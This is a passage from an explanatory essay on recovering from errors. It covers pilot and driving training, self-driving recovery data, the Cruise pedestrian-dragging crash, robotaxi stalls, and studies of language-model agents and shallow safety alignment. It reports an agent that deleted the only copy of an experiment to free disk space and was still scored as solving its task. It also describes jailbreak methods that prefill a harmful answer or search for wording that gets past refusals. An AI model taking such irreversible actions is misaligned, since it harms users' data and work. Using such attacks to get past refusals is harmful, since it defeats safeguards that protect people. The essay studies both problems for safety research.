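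The attempted recovery created the hazardous state on Flight 587; the turbulence itself was not a serious threat. In terms of the loss formula, the training may therefore have raised p instead of failing to raise r. If every disturbance in an exercise is severe, pilots get no practice at leaving mild ones alone.

A correct response to one danger can also lead to another. In Landman and colleagues' first experiment, all the pilots also faced a surprise terrain warning, which required them to climb steeply. Four of the 40 triggered the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and two of them flew into the ground. Both had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that automatically prevent the nose from being raised too far, a protection the simulated aircraft lacked. Landman and colleagues warn that this may be a coincidence, but the pattern resembles that of the simulated robots that fell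 more often once their recovery policy was switched off.

### Does practising mistakes teach mistakes?

Some teaching methods deliberately let people make mistakes. In error management training, learners explore a task with little guidance, and instructors tell them that errors are a useful part of learning. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies comparing this approach with others, such as giving learners exact steps to follow. Learners encouraged to make errors did better overall, by 0.44 standard deviations.

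The benefit appeared only after training. It was also much larger on new kinds of task (0.80) than on tasks like those in training (0.20), as we would expect if learners had become somewhat better at handling unfamiliar problems. But many of the studies taught people to use computer software, where mistakes do little harm and learners see the results at once. Drivers, by contrast, may finish a skid course without finding out how badly they would handle a real skid. The studies also measured performance, which can improve even if a learner makes as many mistakes as before.

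Language models offer a more direct test, because researchers can control how many mistakes are in the training data. A model trained on text that contains errors might reproduce them. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* by training small models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. They inserted wrong steps into the solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step.

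The models solved more of the hard problems when their training data included these corrected mistakes, even at a rate of about one mistake for every two steps. They also made few mistakes on new problems. Mistakes can be common in the training data while each particular mistake is rare. If half of the attempts at a step are wrong, but the wrong ones are spread evenly over ten possibilities, each appears only 5% of the time, compared with 50% for the correct step. A model that picks the most likely continuation will still choose the correct one. The model would be more likely to make mistakes if the same one kept appearing in the training data, or if it chose its steps more randomly.

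The timing of training on corrections also mattered. Models that had learned only from correct solutions gained little when Ye and colleagues adjusted a small number of their parameters using data with corrections, though more extensive training on such data did help. These models were tiny by current standards, and a program could mark the steps of their problems as right or wrong. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to teach far larger models to correct themselves, which lets a model practise on its own mistakes instead of ones a program has inserted.

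## What do self-driving cars do once prevention has failed?

Good drivers keep to the middle of their lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of returning to it. Since around 1990, engineers have created the missing examples artificially, much as Ye and colleagues inserted wrong steps into mathematics problems. These examples teach a car to correct small errors. After a collision or a citywide power cut, a car relies more on fallback procedures that its designers chose in advance, which can do harm in the wrong situation.

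### Making examples of recovery

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It learned from camera images of the road recorded while a person drove, and needed only about five minutes of driving at 4 mph. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes how he supplied the missing examples of recovery. His program shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side and up to 6 degrees off course. It paired each new image with the steering that would bring the van back to the point the person had been aiming for.

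The network could also forget how to take curves if training ended with a long straight stretch. To prevent this, the program kept a store of 200 images and replaced only 15 at a time. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version that discarded ten images the network already handled well and five chosen at random. ALVINN drove on several kinds of road at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed, but neither article compares it with a network trained without the altered images.

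The chipmaker NVIDIA later applied the same idea to much more data. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) collected about 72 hours of human driving. Two extra cameras recorded the road from the left and right of the main one, and software generated views from other positions and angles. The shifts were random, with twice the spread measured in human driving. The team paired each altered image with steering that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. The software treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, so it distorted cars, trees and buildings.

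On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. If each human intervention took six seconds, as Bojarski and colleagues assumed in their simulations, a human intervened about once every five minutes. Their simulator put the car back in the centre of the lane whenever it drifted more than a metre away, so it measured how often the car drifted that far, but not whether the car could have returned by itself.

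### How much did the examples help?

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) compared driving networks trained with and without recovery examples. They worked at Waymo, which now runs robotaxis, and had about 60 days of recorded driving. Their network took as input an overhead drawing of the road, with other vehicles shown as boxes, so they could move the car in the drawing without distorting a camera image. They made each recovery example as follows.

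1. Take a short stretch of recorded driving, and keep its start and end fixed.
2. Move the car's position in the middle by up to half a metre along each axis, and turn the car by up to 60 degrees.
3. Fit a smooth path from the start, through the new position, to the end. Discard the path if it curves too sharply for a real car.
4. Train the network to drive from the new position back to the original path.

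Bansal and colleagues gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one, so that the network would not learn to drift off course. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road. They kept these paths, which gave the network examples of accidents that the human drivers had never had, and added penalties for hitting vehicles and for leaving the road.

A recovery test started the car off-centre and at the wrong angle before a bend, in 20 variations. A network trained only to copy human driving recovered in none of them. When the altered paths were added to its training, it recovered in the half with lower starting speeds. It recovered in all 20 when training also included the penalties and put less emphasis on copying.

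Recovery practice did not obviously worsen simple driving, since every version handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lanes well. When the car had to pass a parked vehicle, the final version hit it in 10% of tests, while the others hit it in about half. But in two of the 20 tests behind a slow car, the final version tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. Recovery practice may not have caused this, because the final version differed from the simplest one in several ways.

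The version that only copied human driving could not recover from any of the disturbed starts, yet it predicted the human driver's path more accurately than the final version did. The usual test on recorded driving would therefore have ranked it higher.

### Disturbed starts with realistic images

ChauffeurNet's method is harder to use with a network that drives directly from camera images, because each new position needs a new set of images. Researchers can now produce these images by reconstructing a recorded scene in three dimensions and rendering it from the new position.

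*SimScale* (2025) uses this kind of simulation to create training data. It first disturbs the car's recorded path so that the car ends up somewhere new, while simulated traffic reacts to it. A "pseudo-expert", a program that stands in for a human driver, then continues from that position, and the driving network learns from the pseudo-expert's path. ChauffeurNet's altered examples changed only the car's own path, so they did not show how other drivers would respond to the car's mistake. Like DAgger, SimScale still depends on the quality of its expert.

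In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) use disturbed starts for testing instead. A planner, the program that chooses the car's path, first plans four seconds of driving from real camera images. It then plans another four seconds from each of a set of artificial starting points, which lie up to two metres to either side of where the human driver ended up, and at various distances ahead or behind. The researchers render the images for these points beforehand, so they can run the tests in parallel.

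They multiply the score from the first stage by a weighted average of the scores from the second. A starting point at distance d from where the planner's own path ended has a weight proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

so the planner's likely mistakes matter most. With σ² = 0.1, their default, and distances in metres, a start half a metre away has about 29% of the weight of one at the endpoint itself. A start one metre away has less than 1%.

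Cao and colleagues scored 83 planners this way, using 244 recorded scenes and 4,164 artificial ones, and compared the scores with results from a full interactive simulation. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 without the second stage. A common measure, the planners' average distance from the human driver's path, had almost no correlation with the full simulation. The disturbed starts improved a test that was already fairly good, although the full simulation only approximates real driving.

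The weights make the score better at predicting everyday performance but less informative about recovery. A planner that seldom drifts by a metre can score well even if it could not recover from that drift. The combined score therefore reflects both p and r, and estimating r alone would require the same weights for every planner. Cao and colleagues also removed starting points where the car had already hit something, left the road, driven the wrong way or run a red light, so their test covers recovery from small errors but not what a car does after an accident.

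### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car crossed an intersection in San Francisco next to a Nissan driven by a person. The Nissan hit a pedestrian crossing against the signal and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which then hit her. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the events in a review that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The times below start from the Cruise car's impact.

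1. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, about 21 feet ahead.
2. The car began to brake and steer right 0.25 seconds before the impact. Its sensors had detected an obstacle but no longer identified it as a pedestrian.
3. The car hit her at 18.6 mph. She was low on the ground, where the laser sensors could see little more than a raised leg, and the collision software wrongly concluded that the impact was at the side of the car.
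4. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped after 1.78 seconds.
5. At 1.83 seconds, the car began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.
6. At 5.8 seconds, a mismatch between the speeds of the wheels triggered another stop. The car came to rest three seconds later.

She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

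Pulling over is often sensible after a collision, because it gets the car out of traffic. Cruise explains in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that its cars would pull over after many collisions and stay still after others, depending on what they had hit, where and how hard. Exponent concluded that the software would have made an emergency stop if it had recognised a frontal impact. An error in the car's map also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong.

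Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car's response would have been reasonable after a minor side collision, but its actual situation was different and much more dangerous. Pilots can make a similar mistake if they use the recovery for a stalled tail on a stalled wing. More practice at pulling over would not have helped this car, because it needed to recognise when not to pull over.

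The check on wheel speeds helped because it responded to any abnormal movement of the car, whatever the cause, so it could work without locating the pedestrian. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman's main criticism of the response is that the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. The company's remote staff connected only when the car was already pulling over. The car's sensors had followed the pedestrian until shortly before the impact, and a side camera showed her legs throughout. Koopman argues that the software should have treated her disappearance as a reason to wait for human approval. Exponent agrees that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

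They disagree more about whether the car should have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking the moment she landed in its lane, and that a human driver probably could not have stopped in time. Koopman replies that the danger was visible earlier. The car had tracked her as she stopped in the Nissan's path, but its software checked only for collisions involving the car itself, so it did not check whether the Nissan would hit her. In either case, the dragging was a separate harm that the car could have prevented after the impact.

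Cruise's cars would have learned little about such situations from ordinary driving. The accident was the company's first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, five million miles would produce 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions on average. To work out when the problem could recur, Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and simulating similar events. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car still.

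### When is stopping the safe choice?

The car was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the state a vehicle enters when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The definition, from the engineering organisation SAE, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the stop need not have the lowest possible risk.

Cruise's plan for reaching one depended on how much of the car still worked. Exponent's review includes the company's five "degraded states".

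| Degraded state | Condition of the car | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Continue until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Fault in a safety system, but still able to drive | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
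| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in its lane |

A car with a serious fault may have to stop in a place that a working car would avoid. Stopping there can still be the best option, because driving on with the fault would be dangerous. The choice is harder when the car works normally but its software cannot determine with confidence what to do.

Suppose a self-driving car has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing if it crosses an intersection without help, and a 1 in 500,000 chance for every minute it waits in the road. Assuming remote staff can remove the risk of crossing, waiting for them is safer only if they answer within five minutes, after which the risk of waiting exceeds the risk of crossing without help.

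A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused long waits. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city. More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and in at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car manually.

Waymo's cars had a rule to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes asked remote staff to confirm it was safe to go, and the power cut caused a spike in requests that created a backlog. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the cut also disrupted mobile networks, which can leave cars out of contact with the staff. The counts of stalled cars and crossed signals come from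 different organisations and measure different things, so they can't be combined into a failure rate.

A queue of this kind can grow quickly. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute but 50 arrive, 600 cars will be waiting after 20 minutes. The next car to request help will wait half an hour, even if each request takes only seconds to answer. In the example above, crossing without help would have been safer.

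The Cruise collision seems to support the opposite policy. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that the car could have avoided the dragging by waiting for remote confirmation before it moved. The two conclusions are compatible because the situations differ in how dangerous it is to move and how many cars need help. A car that has just hit someone has a strong reason to stay still, and such collisions are rare enough for staff to respond to each one immediately. Moving through a dark traffic signal is less dangerous, but a power cut affects hundreds of cars at the same time.

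The loss formula used so far treats the cost of harm, C, as fixed for each episode, but it isn't fixed when a fleet's cars all fail together. One stopped car is an inconvenience, but Axios raises the risk that hundreds can block the roads people need in an earthquake, flood or fire. During the blackout, Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo later began updating its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

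Large stoppages continued in 2026. On 31 March, more than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped at about the same time in Wuhan. Some passengers could not open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. A few were stuck for up to 90 minutes, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), which cites the city's traffic police for the malfunction but gives no clear cause. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the holiday, and that one caught fire after driving over a lit firework.

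By August, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, and its cars kept encountering situations for which they had no scripted response, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). News reports cannot show how often the cars handle such situations well, because journalists rarely cover those cases.

### What crash rates leave out

Crash rates avoid that bias if companies report every crash, and they are a better guide to overall safety than a handful of incidents. But like the accident rates in the skid-training studies, they do not separate avoidance from recovery. They also omit what happens after the impact, so the Cruise collision would count as one crash whether or not the car had dragged the pedestrian. And they exclude failures that don't involve a collision, such as a robotaxi blocking an intersection for an hour.

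Rates of serious harm are also very uncertain. One pedestrian injury in five million miles is compatible with a true rate between about one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million miles (95% confidence interval). An estimate of how well the car responds after such an injury would be based on a single case.

Two fleets with the same crash rate can also respond differently to an emergency. Suppose one enters 10 hazardous states per million miles and recovers from 90% of them, while the other enters two and recovers from half. Each has one crash per million miles. If a power cut then puts each fleet into 100 extra hazardous states, and their recovery rates stay the same, the first will have about 10 extra crashes and the second about 50.

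## Why do language-model agents struggle to recover from their own errors?

Each piece of text a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next, as do the results of any commands it gives. One mistake therefore changes every later input, much as one steering error changes every later view of the road. Some mistakes also change things outside the model's input, for example by deleting a file or charging a customer twice.

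In these failures of competence, the agent tries to do its task but does it badly. An agent that continues misconduct it has already started can look similar, but the causes may be different.

### Do errors in the context cause more errors?

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a long task made of very easy steps. The context held a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

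All but the two smallest of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each turn right would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). The real models' accuracy fell as the task went on, even though earlier wrong totals didn't count against them. A turn was marked correct if the model added the new number properly to whatever total it had reached.

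The decline could have come from the length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when every earlier answer was correct, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The task and the number of turns stayed the same, so this extra decline must have come from the errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

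One suggested cause is that models are trained to predict text. The most likely continuation of a transcript full of mistakes is another mistake, and a model that has learned to continue text well may supply one. The kart left the road because the view was unfamiliar, but a transcript full of mistakes may be quite familiar to a language model, as the kind of text in which more mistakes follow.

Larger models handled long contexts better, but not errors in them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate on turn 100 when all earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy still dropped as the share of wrong earlier answers rose.

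Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3, the only family of reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested this way. With thinking mode on, these models did equally well on turn 100 whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all were. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. They may also have approached each turn afresh because the context no longer contained their reasoning from earlier turns. The experiment doesn't show how much either explanation contributes. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step, however, did not remove the effect.

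Asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, because the checks used up space in the context and sometimes contained new errors. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, but this only works if the task doesn't depend on anything older.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that the agent's behavior resembled it in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In those cases, the agent typically repeated an earlier mistake until the task failed. The figures are rough, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find a better approach.

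Ordinary conversations show a related problem. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations and found that models performed 39% worse on average when a request was revealed bit by bit than when the same request was given all at once. The models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early, and then relied on it too heavily. But the timing of the information also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the model's own errors the way the planted answers do.

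### What happens after an agent's first mistake?

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in which agents attempted realistic tasks in software repair, command-line work or biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in a run. In software repair, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. At the command line, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

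Self-conditioning, a difficult stretch of the task, or a file damaged by the first error could each produce this pattern. Nobody planted these errors, so the figures can't show which explanation is right.

Streaks of errors were usually short. If the chance of an error depended only on the previous step, a streak would last about 1.7 steps on average in software repair (1 / 0.596) and 2.4 at the command line (1 / 0.419). Agents therefore soon went back to taking reasonable steps, but only 30.5% of runs with an identifiable first mistake succeeded. An agent can act sensibly after a mistake without undoing it. In about 84% of failed software and command-line runs, the last step was correct when judged by itself.

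After a first mistake, agents went on to solve about three-quarters of software-repair tasks but fewer than a fifth of command-line tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback. In software repair, a failing test exposes a mistake and a passing one confirms the fix, while the command-line tasks provide less feedback of this kind. The tasks also differ in difficulty and other ways, so the comparison does not show that feedback is the cause, though the explanation is consistent with other research. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside information.

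Agents were about as likely to recover from a mistake whether or not they noticed it. Rahman and colleagues used AI judges to check whether an agent's later reasoning acknowledged its first mistake. In software repair, agents solved 76% of tasks whether or not they had noticed. In command-line tasks, they solved 18% when they had noticed and 16% when they hadn't. Combining the two domains would make noticing look harmful, because agents noticed more often in command-line tasks, where they rarely recovered whether or not they noticed.

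Noticing a mistake may still help agents recover from it, despite these figures. Agents may be more likely to notice serious mistakes, which are harder to repair, and this could hide a benefit. They may also notice too late, since they usually noticed only after an error message.

An agent that knows something has gone wrong may not know where, and if it repairs the wrong step, the original mistake remains. Rahman and colleagues asked six AI models to find the first mistake in completed runs that had failed. The best accuracy was 26.8% in software repair and 32.3% at the command line, although the models were much better at judging whether a run had failed.

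Rahman and colleagues describe their recovery results as directional, because the samples are smaller than for their other findings. Most of the runs came from models released in 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer agents may recover more often. The recovery rate also excludes the roughly 43% of failed runs in which the problem built up gradually and no single mistake was decisive.

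### How often do agents repair individual errors?

Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, counted repairs of individual errors because a run can succeed despite an unrepaired error, or fail for another reason after a good repair. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks that require a series of actions with software tools. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, identified the errors and judged whether later steps had repaired them.

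| | Both benchmarks | BFCL-v3 (general tool use) | τ²-bench (customer service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 83.7% | 79.4% | 96.0% |
| Steps with an error | 19.5% | 16.3% | 28.7% |
| Errors later repaired | 18.7% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent repaired all of them | 14.2% | 18.0% | 3.4% |

Agents had a similar chance of repairing any given error on the two benchmarks, but they repaired all the errors in a run much less often on τ²-bench. More errors per run could explain this difference. If an agent makes two errors and has a 17.5% chance of repairing each, independently, it will repair both only about 3% of the time.

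Li and Cai describe a case in which a version of the model that they had trained further corrected its own error. The agent had to set a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. It converted the amount to dollars but entered 20,000 anyway. While reasoning before its next action, it noticed the mismatch, and it changed the limit to 2,857.14. The repair was easy because the correct figure was already in the context and the new limit replaced the old one.

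### What if the agent cannot tell what happened?

Suppose an agent charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice. If the payment had failed and the agent gave up, the subscription would lapse. The agent needs to find out whether the payment went through, and it cannot tell from the connection error.

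*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on lost confirmations of this kind in 12 simulated workflows, including payments, database changes and software releases. Each trial had an undisturbed run and a run with the fault, both from the same starting conditions. Recovery meant finishing the task without leaving out or duplicating any action. Two small Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 83.5% of 2,880 undisturbed runs and 39.0% of the runs with the fault. In the trials where the undisturbed run succeeded, they recovered from the fault 46.7% of the time.

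Recovery depends on both the model and the rule the experimenters set for responding to an error. Under the simplest rule, the system repeated the failed action up to three times. The small Llama models recovered 42.8% of the time under this rule, while two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered only 21.5% of the time, although they completed 79.2% of undisturbed runs overall. With only 12 workflows, the gap could be chance, but there is no sign that a more capable model solves the problem.

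Sah and colleagues also tested the commercial models with the fault at different points in four multi-stage workflows. The table shows how often the agents recovered in trials where the run without the fault had succeeded.

| Response to the error | Fault before the action began | Fault partway through | Action complete but confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the action | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
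| Repeat it with a label that lets some servers ignore duplicates | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check whether it happened before repeating it | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

When the action had never begun, repeating it was safe and the three rules did equally well. When only the confirmation was missing, checking first helped a lot. When the action was half finished, checking helped much less and worked in only one of the four workflows. In another, the interruption left a lock file that blocked later commands, and the agent did not remove it. An agent that knows the true state still fails to recover if it can't or doesn't take the action that would repair it.

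The clearest evidence about a cause comes from a test in which Sah and colleagues changed the servers but not the models. Originally, the servers in only three of the 12 workflows used the labels to ignore duplicates. When the servers in all 12 did so, the commercial models' recovery rate rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, and no duplicates occurred. Since the models were the same, most of their failures must have come from repeated actions that the servers could have ignored.

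But a lost confirmation is a fault in the connection, and agents may handle such faults differently from their own mistakes. Li and Cai report that models tested on the ReflecTool-Bench benchmark were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors that came from outside.

### Can agents return to an earlier state?

One way to recover is to undo the damage and continue from an earlier point. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that control a computer by mouse and keyboard can do this.

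1. Record an agent completing a task. Keep the recording only if replaying its actions succeeds three times in a row.
2. Replay the recording up to a chosen step, then have the same model deliberately take one or more wrong actions.
3. Let the agent act for a limited number of steps.
4. Compare the screen with how it looked before the wrong actions, then replay the rest of the recording. The agent has recovered if the screen matches and the replay completes the task.

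The replay in step 4 can reveal hidden damage, such as a changed settings file, that would not show up on the screen.

In one version of the test, the agents continued the task without being told to restore the earlier state. The table shows how often they restored it in a Linux environment.

| Agent | Up to 2 steps allowed | Up to 10 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 6% |
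| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7% | 8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 1% | 1% |

More steps led to less recovery in the top three agents, probably because they were moving forward with the task. An agent that fixes a mistake and then carries on would fail this test, because the recorded actions would no longer fit the new state. The low rates therefore show that agents seldom restore an earlier state unprompted, but not that they seldom finish the task after a mistake.

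In another version, Bang and colleagues told the agents to restore the earlier state and showed them a picture of it. Success rates rose by about 18 percentage points on average across the Linux and Windows tests. So part of the problem is that the agents don't try to go back by default, even when they can.

An incomplete restoration can cause new mistakes if the agent assumes it worked. In one example, an agent had to change a document's font. After the attempted restoration, a terminal window covered the font menu, but the agent tried to scroll through the menu as if it were still open.

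Adding a restoration stage to ordinary runs had little effect on task success. Success rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B and from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Each figure averages only two benchmark runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Some mistakes cannot be undone. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The experiment could not be recovered, but the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

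Such actions probably explain only a small share of failed tasks. Rahman and colleagues' main AI judge found 65 unsafe actions in the 2,518 runs and classed three-quarters of them as irreversible. They matter more for safety than for the success rate, because they can cause serious harm even when the agent completes its task.

### Did training to avoid errors cause the problem?

Agents may recover badly because their training contained too few examples of recovery. In support of this, Ye and colleagues found that adding corrected mistakes to the training data helped small mathematics models solve more hard problems. However, the experiment measured correct answers, not how often a model recovered from a given mistake.

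The agent studies provide less evidence about training. Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of errors in the context, and Sah and colleagues isolated the effect of servers that accept duplicates. Both groups, like Rahman and colleagues, tested models that were already trained. None of the three studies varied how much a model was trained to avoid errors, so they can't show whether such training made recovery worse.

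Li and Cai came closer by testing the same model before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for completing tasks. The model made fewer errors, but its repair rates hardly changed. In the terms used for other agents, p fell and r stayed about the same. This suggests that learning to make fewer errors does not by itself teach an agent to repair them, and gives no sign that it removes an existing skill. (A version with added recovery practice repaired 2.5 percentage points more errors than the one with ordinary training.)

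But the two versions made different errors, and the different mix could hide a change in how well the agent recovers. To rule this out, Li and Cai would need to test both versions starting from the same mistakes.

Bang and colleagues suggest that training did remove some skill from EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Both had extra training in computer use, based heavily on recordings that move steadily towards the goal, and both generally gained less than the other agents from an instruction to go back. But they also differ from the other agents in size and base model.

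Their results also varied a lot between tests. In one set of short tests on Linux, UI-TARS-1.5-7B restored the earlier state 27–32% of the time when told to, while EvoCUA-32B managed at most 4%. On Windows, EvoCUA-32B succeeded 14–20% of the time, so it had not lost the skill altogether. Researchers would have to run the same tests on the model from before the extra training to find out whether that training weakened the skill.

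## Does a well-behaved language model stay so after it has begun to misbehave?

A language model that has started to do something harmful can still stop, for example by breaking off a dangerous answer or abandoning an attack halfway through, but it may not do so even though it is able to. Recovering from an ordinary error, such as entering the wrong number, is different because the agent has to find and repair the mistake, which may be beyond its skill.

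A model that has begun to misbehave could continue for two reasons. Safety training may have changed only how its replies begin. The misconduct may also serve as evidence of what sort of author is writing, leading the model to continue in the same character.

### Safety training that changes only the first few words

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, a pattern they call shallow alignment. In their tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

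Those openings alone prevent many harmful answers. The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 requests. When Qi and colleagues made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. The model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who start by refusing seldom go on to comply. Most of the benefit of safety training can therefore come from changing only how replies begin.

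To see whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each request and fed it to both versions of the model, one token at a time. At each position, they compared the models' predictions for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

where P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the models with and without safety training give to token v, and the sum covers every possible token. D is zero when the predictions are identical. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so a few words into a harmful answer, safety training had little effect on what came next.

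Their explanation resembles the one for behaviour cloning. The example answers people write for training don't begin by explaining how to make a bomb and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, but a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalised for continuing. Training can therefore make full harmful answers rare by reducing p, here the chance of a bad opening, even if r, the chance of turning back after one, stays at zero.

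Qi and colleagues measured r separately by giving the model the start of a harmful answer and letting it continue. They then trained the model to recover from such a start, using examples built as follows.

1. Take a harmful request, a harmful answer to it, and a refusal.
2. Half the time, discard the harmful answer. Otherwise, keep its first k tokens, with k chosen at random from 1 to 100.
3. Put the refusal straight after those tokens, even if this interrupts a sentence.
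4. Train the model to predict the refusal, but not the harmful tokens before it.

Step 4 trains the model to recover without training it to misbehave. DART similarly trains a robot on the expert's intended actions and not on the noise added to them. Qi and colleagues used only 256 examples, each containing a request, an answer and a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary requests and the model's original answers to change its other behaviour as little as possible.

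| Tokens of a harmful answer supplied | Harmful replies before recovery training | Harmful replies after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Recovery training also helped against attacks that do not supply the opening of a harmful reply. The share of harmful replies fell from 54.9% to 11.3% when testers varied how randomly the model chose its words, and from 36.5% to 18.4% when they used a program to search for wording that got past its refusals. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by at most 1.3 points. But the harmful openings in the main test were much like those in training, so the results do not show that the model would stop partway through a different kind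 of misconduct, such as one during a long task with software tools.

Shallow alignment is also easy to undo by accident. Training the original model to summarise harmless conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. When Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%.

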